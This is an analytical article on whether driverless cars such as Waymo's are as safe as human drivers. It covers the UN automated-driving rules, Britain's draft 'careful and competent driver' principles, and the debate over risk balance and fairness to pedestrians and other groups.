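Waymo's record supports the claim that its driverless service had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver would have had on a similar mix of streets. The claim covers surface streets in the parts of five American urban areas where the service operated, up to June 2026. The best estimate is 82% fewer crashes, or 74% without the correction for unreported crashes. The difference is so large that the choice of non-inferiority margin doesn't matter. Severity weights hardly matter either, because the fleet also did better on serious injuries. They could matter only if deaths count for far more than other serious injuries.

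The claim applies to the whole service, including the remote staff who help the cars in unclear situations. It doesn't cover freeways, snow, new cities or software that Waymo hasn't released yet. IIHS president David Harkey made a similarly limited claim in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

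Other companies can't claim this result for their own cars. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but the researchers couldn't calculate a rate because they didn't have Cruise's mileage. Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human crash rate that IIHS found in Austin, where Tesla began its service, an average driver would have about a one in four chance of driving that far without a reportable crash.

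## Legal standards for matching a human driver, and whether matching is enough

Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, but the new UN rules and British law on driverless cars set a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. That phrase doesn't specify a crash rate, so someone has to turn it into a test before a certifier can apply it, and the choice of test can decide which cars pass.

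### What the UN rules require and when they apply

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. There are two sets because countries belong to different treaties. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) says both cover systems that do all the driving, including those that work only in certain situations and then hand control back to a person.

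| | Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| How it takes effect | One country approves a vehicle, and the other participating countries recognise the approval | Each country writes the requirements into its own law |
| Position in early December 2026 | Still a draft under the treaty | Adopted, but binding only where a country has made it law |

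The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on July 30. It becomes law six months later, no earlier than the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the other regulation depends on national legislation. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) say that China is preparing a national version with additional and more detailed requirements. The United States supported the rules, but its road safety regulator is updating only voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

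The central requirement of Regulation No. 185 is that an automated driving system must, "as a general concept", deliver a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and ..." (quoted in the British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The regulation gives no crash rate or reaction time that would show this. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must keep reporting on the cars once they are in use. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

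The sentence specifies a comparison group but omits the severity weights and confidence level found in the general form of a parity claim. "At least equivalent" seems to set the non-inferiority margin at zero. A car exactly as safe as the reference driver would nearly always fail a statistical test with that margin, but a safety case doesn't have to contain such a test.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports objected to this vagueness in comments to the US regulator. Its director of safety advocacy, William Wallace, wrote that the comparison needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria", according to Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*.

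### How two certifiers could reach different verdicts

The forum's experts have written a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules, and submitted it to the forum's session of November 16–20, 2026. It adds no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed wording on the competent and careful driver. Under this wording, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They can use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and no approach is presumed better than another.

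A reference driver is a model of how a person would respond, like the always-attentive driver in Waymo's simulations. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second. The distance a driver needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

Suppose two certifiers both assume that a human driver travelling at 30 mph brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which takes 12.8 metres. The first uses a reaction time of 1.6 seconds, which respondents to a British government inquiry said courts consider reasonable, so its reference driver stops in about 34 metres. The second uses one second because it thinks a careful driver in a busy street would be ready to brake, so its reference driver stops in about 26 metres. A car that needs 30 metres to stop passes the first test and fails the second.

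A third certifier might test behaviour by checking whether the car slows down beside a row of parked vans that could hide a pedestrian. If the same car slows to 20 miles an hour there, it can stop in about 17 metres, well within either limit. This certifier could reasonably pass the car for anticipating the danger, even though it reacts more slowly than the second certifier's reference driver. Conversely, a car with excellent reactions could pass both stopping tests but fail the third certifier's test because it doesn't slow down beside the vans.

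All three certifiers would have applied the rules correctly. They are most likely to disagree about cars close to the human standard, since a car far better than people should pass any sensible test. But a manufacturer that chooses its approach after seeing the results can pick one its car passes, just as a developer can pick a weak comparison group. Mutual recognition makes the problem worse, because approval from the most lenient authority would count in the other participating countries.

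Regulators are trying to limit such differences. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they held the first of a series of workshops on October 15, 2026, to compare how they interpret the rules. Manufacturers could also declare their approach before testing and report how the car performs under the main alternatives. A certifier would then at least know whether the verdict depended on the choice of approach.

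### The standards that Britain considered

To drive itself in Britain, a car will need both approval under the UN rules and a decision by the Secretary of State for Transport, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that it can travel safely and legally without a driver. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. The Act requires the principles to aim both to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer than they would be without these cars.

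The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three possible standards:

| A car should be | What this would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | It matches someone who is skilled, sober and paying attention |
| As safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault | It causes no crashes for which it is to blame |
| Safer overall than the average driver | It beats a crash rate that includes drunk and distracted drivers |

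The third standard is the easiest to measure and the least demanding. A car could meet the second, stricter-sounding standard while often failing to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen give the example of a fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, but that is never to blame. They therefore want automated cars to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes in total (*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, 2024).

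Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on which standard to use. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated cars could meet the proposed one.

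The draft principles, published in June 2026, set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The Department for Transport argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay the cars and their safety benefits. The lack of a definition is a weak argument, because the department also found that its earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The risk of delay is a better one, though the department did not estimate how long the delay would be or how many people would die because of it.

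A companion document, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses to that call for evidence. Some respondents thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired or distracted, while others called it realistic. A few said that "careful and competent" isn't an objective measure, and that court decisions on careless driving don't supply one.

### Why ministers chose behaviours over a number

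One alternative was a numerical target, such as requiring automated cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest tenth of drivers. The department rejected this for now, mainly because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target. Collision statistics also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a new car. Crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, so local comparisons would be unreliable.

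The department is right about deaths. Koopman and Widen put the British rate at one death per 192 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 576 million miles without a death to show a lower rate, which is far more than a small trial could cover.

The argument is weaker for injuries and minor collisions, which are far more common. It also applies mainly to the decision before launch. The government must report every year on whether authorised cars are meeting the Act's two aims, and it can hardly do that without some figure for how safe careful and competent drivers are. The draft therefore only postpones the choice of a number.

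The ten draft principles instead describe how a car should behave. Among other things, it should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, act predictably, and respond safely to the emergency services. The department reasons that if cars behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers.

Some evidence links driving behaviour to crashes. A European Commission study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, examined recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If we picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random and judged their risk by the distance to the vehicle in front, we would rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. But these were human drivers, and automated cars may crash for other reasons.

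Driving examiners infer safety from behaviour. After watching a person for less than an hour, an examiner can assume that someone who handles a roundabout well will also recognise a child chasing a ball, but can't assume this about a machine, which may make mistakes that no human driver would. However, a person may drive carefully for the examiner and recklessly the next weekend, whereas a car running the same software should drive no better during its test than afterwards, unless its developer has tuned it to the test. A behavioural assessment may therefore be better evidence of how carefully a car will drive than of how carefully a person will, but worse evidence of the car's competence in situations the examiner didn't test.

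### Finding the careful driver

Under principle 10, any human data a manufacturer uses to support its case in Britain should come from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also adequately represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules".

This rules out most existing baselines, since ordinary crash statistics include impaired and distracted drivers. The department cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that automated cars can outperform average drivers, but that comparison would fail principle 10 because it covers American roads and all kinds of drivers.

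The principle also describes a way of driving more than a group of people. Nearly everyone is sometimes distracted, and many usually careful people sometimes speed, so excluding every driver who had ever done either would leave few. A better method would be to record a large sample of British drivers with cameras and other sensors, and keep only the stretches in which they were attentive and obeying the rules. Researchers would then have to decide, for example, whether a glance at the radio counts as distraction. A strict definition would lower the human crash rate in the remaining stretches and make the standard harder to meet.

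The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is developing a way to assess automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control a car's speed within its lane. According to the Department for Transport, RDW is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors then compare the system's driving with human standards in various categories.

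This definition is much easier to apply than the British one because an authority could test a group of successful applicants on the same routes as the car. It also sets a fairly high level of skill. Participants in workshops for the British government similarly proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. But an entry requirement only sets a minimum, and the average successful applicant may drive considerably better. Applicants also know that someone is watching, so the assessment shows how well they can drive rather than how carefully they normally drive. The definition would suit a behavioural comparison better than a comparison of crash rates, since a few hundred applicants would have too few crashes to give a reliable rate.

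Britain hasn't settled any of this yet. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the government doesn't appear to have published its response. ITS UK, a transport technology industry association, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

### Whether "as safe as a person" means "acceptable"

Even if a certifier solved all these problems and established that a car is exactly as safe as a careful and competent driver, that might not be enough to justify allowing the car on the road.

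Railways have long used this kind of reasoning. The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good", requires a new rail system to have a total risk no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. Because only the total counts, a driverless metro may trap more people in its doors if it prevents enough collisions to compensate. Engineers can use the risk of a system the public already accepts as the limit, so they don't have to decide from first principles how many deaths are acceptable.

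A German ethics commission proposed a similar rule for automated cars in 2017. It said licensing them is justifiable only if they are expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it called a positive balance of risks. This is slightly stricter than GAMAB because it requires an improvement. Koopman and Widen use "positive risk balance" for the looser requirement that an automated car be no less safe than a human driver and ideally safer. They report that the German car industry has since treated positive risk balance as its main guide to acceptable safety.

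The reasoning is less convincing for roads than for railways because many people don't accept the present level of risk on the roads. The British government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. A car that only matched today's average driver would contribute nothing to that target. Using a careful and competent driver as the standard helps, but nobody has measured by how much.

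A standard that only requires a car to match human drivers also gives the manufacturer no reason to fix a fault once the car has passed. Suppose a cheap software change would halve the number of cyclists that a car injures. Under GAMAB, the manufacturer would not have to make the change if the car already matched human drivers. British safety regulation generally requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which would oblige the manufacturer to make it. The two rules work well together, with human performance as the minimum and a further duty to make reasonable improvements.

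The public may also want more than parity. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based study in which people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at about a hundred times as safe. These figures are a poor guide to where the legal limit should be, because people who answer such questions don't see the harm done by delaying the cars until they are that safe. Still, the figures suggest that a company that advertises its cars as "as safe as a person" shouldn't expect the public to be patient after a fatal crash.

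### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should be at least as safe as people overall. They object to treating this as sufficient, partly because a good total can shift risk from one group to another. Suppose a country replaced all its human drivers with automated cars, with this result:

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 700 | 400 |
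| Pedestrians | 200 | 260 |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 |

The cars meet both GAMAB and positive risk balance because they prevent a quarter of all deaths. But 60 more pedestrians die each year, and pedestrians gain little from a technology that mainly protects people in cars. Koopman and Widen think the public is unlikely to accept this transfer of risk to pedestrians, especially to children, disabled people or others who are particularly vulnerable.

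Their second objection concerns negligence. If a computer runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, the company may reply that its cars have halved deaths overall. A human driver couldn't use that defence, because a court judges what the driver did on that occasion, and having saved a thousand lives doesn't excuse a negligent killing. Koopman and Widen want a computer's driving held to the same legal standard as a person's, with the manufacturer responsible. The objection is stronger when a whole fleet shares the software that ran the light.

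They also argue that a total doesn't show whether the risks are distributed fairly. Companies may test unfinished cars in poor districts, whose residents would probably receive less compensation if the cars injured them. People on the road today may bear extra risk so that later users get safer cars. Blame can also fall unfairly. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the test driver hadn't been paying attention and that Uber's safety culture was seriously deficient. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge.

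Automated cars can have a better average safety record than human-driven cars even if the computer drives worse than people do. Suppose new automated cars have 10% fewer deaths per mile than the average human-driven car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. A person driving the same new car might be safer still. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system makes up for the computer's mistakes. The subsidy wouldn't matter to someone choosing between the new car and an older one without automatic braking, but it would matter to someone who could buy the same new car and drive it themselves. A fair comparison therefore has to match the vehicles as well as the drivers.

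Another gap in the careful-driver standard is that it judges one driver at a time. A person who stops at a dark traffic light is being careful, but hundreds of robotaxis doing so at once can block a city's ambulances. UN experts may address part of this in the next version of their rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain, in a paper for the experts' October 2026 meeting, suggested considering requirements for what a car should do when the remote help it expects isn't available.

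### Waiting costs lives

Supporters of early deployment reply that people die while regulators wait for a better car. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, as the source of the popular idea that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should be allowed on the road. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, such cars would save 10 lives a year if they did a tenth of all driving. Waiting five years for a safer car would mean 50 more deaths.

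The calculation is correct if the cars are 10% safer. If they are 10% more dangerous, the same decision causes 50 extra deaths instead of preventing 50, and nobody could tell which was true from early data on deaths. Even if the human death rate were known exactly, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement would require the cars to drive far enough for human drivers to have caused about 760 deaths. At the British rate, that is nearly 150 billion miles. The argument for deploying quickly is much stronger when the safety advantage is large and measured, as with Waymo's injury crashes, than when a developer predicts a small one.

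Even a large lead over human drivers doesn't justify every risk. If a company can correct a known danger to pedestrians in a month, the lives saved by launching today have to be measured against a one-month delay, not a five-year one. Regulators can also allow cars in some places and not others, so they rarely have to choose between full deployment and none.

### Adding conditions for particular groups

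A second reply is to accept the objection about risk transfer and add a condition on how risk is distributed, alongside the one on total risk. Under Britain's principle 6, self-driving cars should improve road safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness.

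The cars in the example above would surely fail, since they raise pedestrian deaths by 30% while making everyone else safer. A 2% rise would be harder to judge, because the cars wouldn't have improved safety for all, but the increase might not be disproportionate. The department's explanation, that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, is stricter than the principle's second phrase. A certifier would need to know which of the two applies and how large an increase the test has to rule out.

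Each extra condition also requires more evidence. If a car is safer for each of five groups, and its manufacturer has an 80% chance of proving this for any one group, the chance of proving it for all five is only 33%, assuming the results are independent. The manufacturer can collect more data, or the regulator can accept weaker proof for small groups at first and tighten the requirement as the fleet grows. The second option gets the cars onto the road sooner but leaves the small groups less well protected in the early years, so the regulator should at least publish the results for those groups separately.

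Conditions can also address negligence. Principle 1 requires cars to follow traffic law whatever their crash rate, and the department says the principles could help regulators judge individual collisions and decide on penalties. Courts can also hold a manufacturer liable for one car's conduct even if the whole fleet was safe enough to authorise. American regulators already act on particular faults. Tesla had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs, without anyone first having to show that they crashed more often than others.

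Unfair distribution is harder to fix with a condition on crashes. Principle 6 protects groups of road users, such as cyclists, but it doesn't mention poor neighbourhoods or who should bear the risks of early trials. Some respondents asked the government to monitor whether safety is the same across demographic groups and whether services reach deprived areas. The department recorded no disability organisations among the respondents, although others worried that cars might fail to recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs.

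Cities may set their own conditions. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) discussed criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. These included road danger, congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety from harassment and other harm, and cooperation with the emergency services. A car could match the most careful driver in London and still be inaccessible to wheelchair users.
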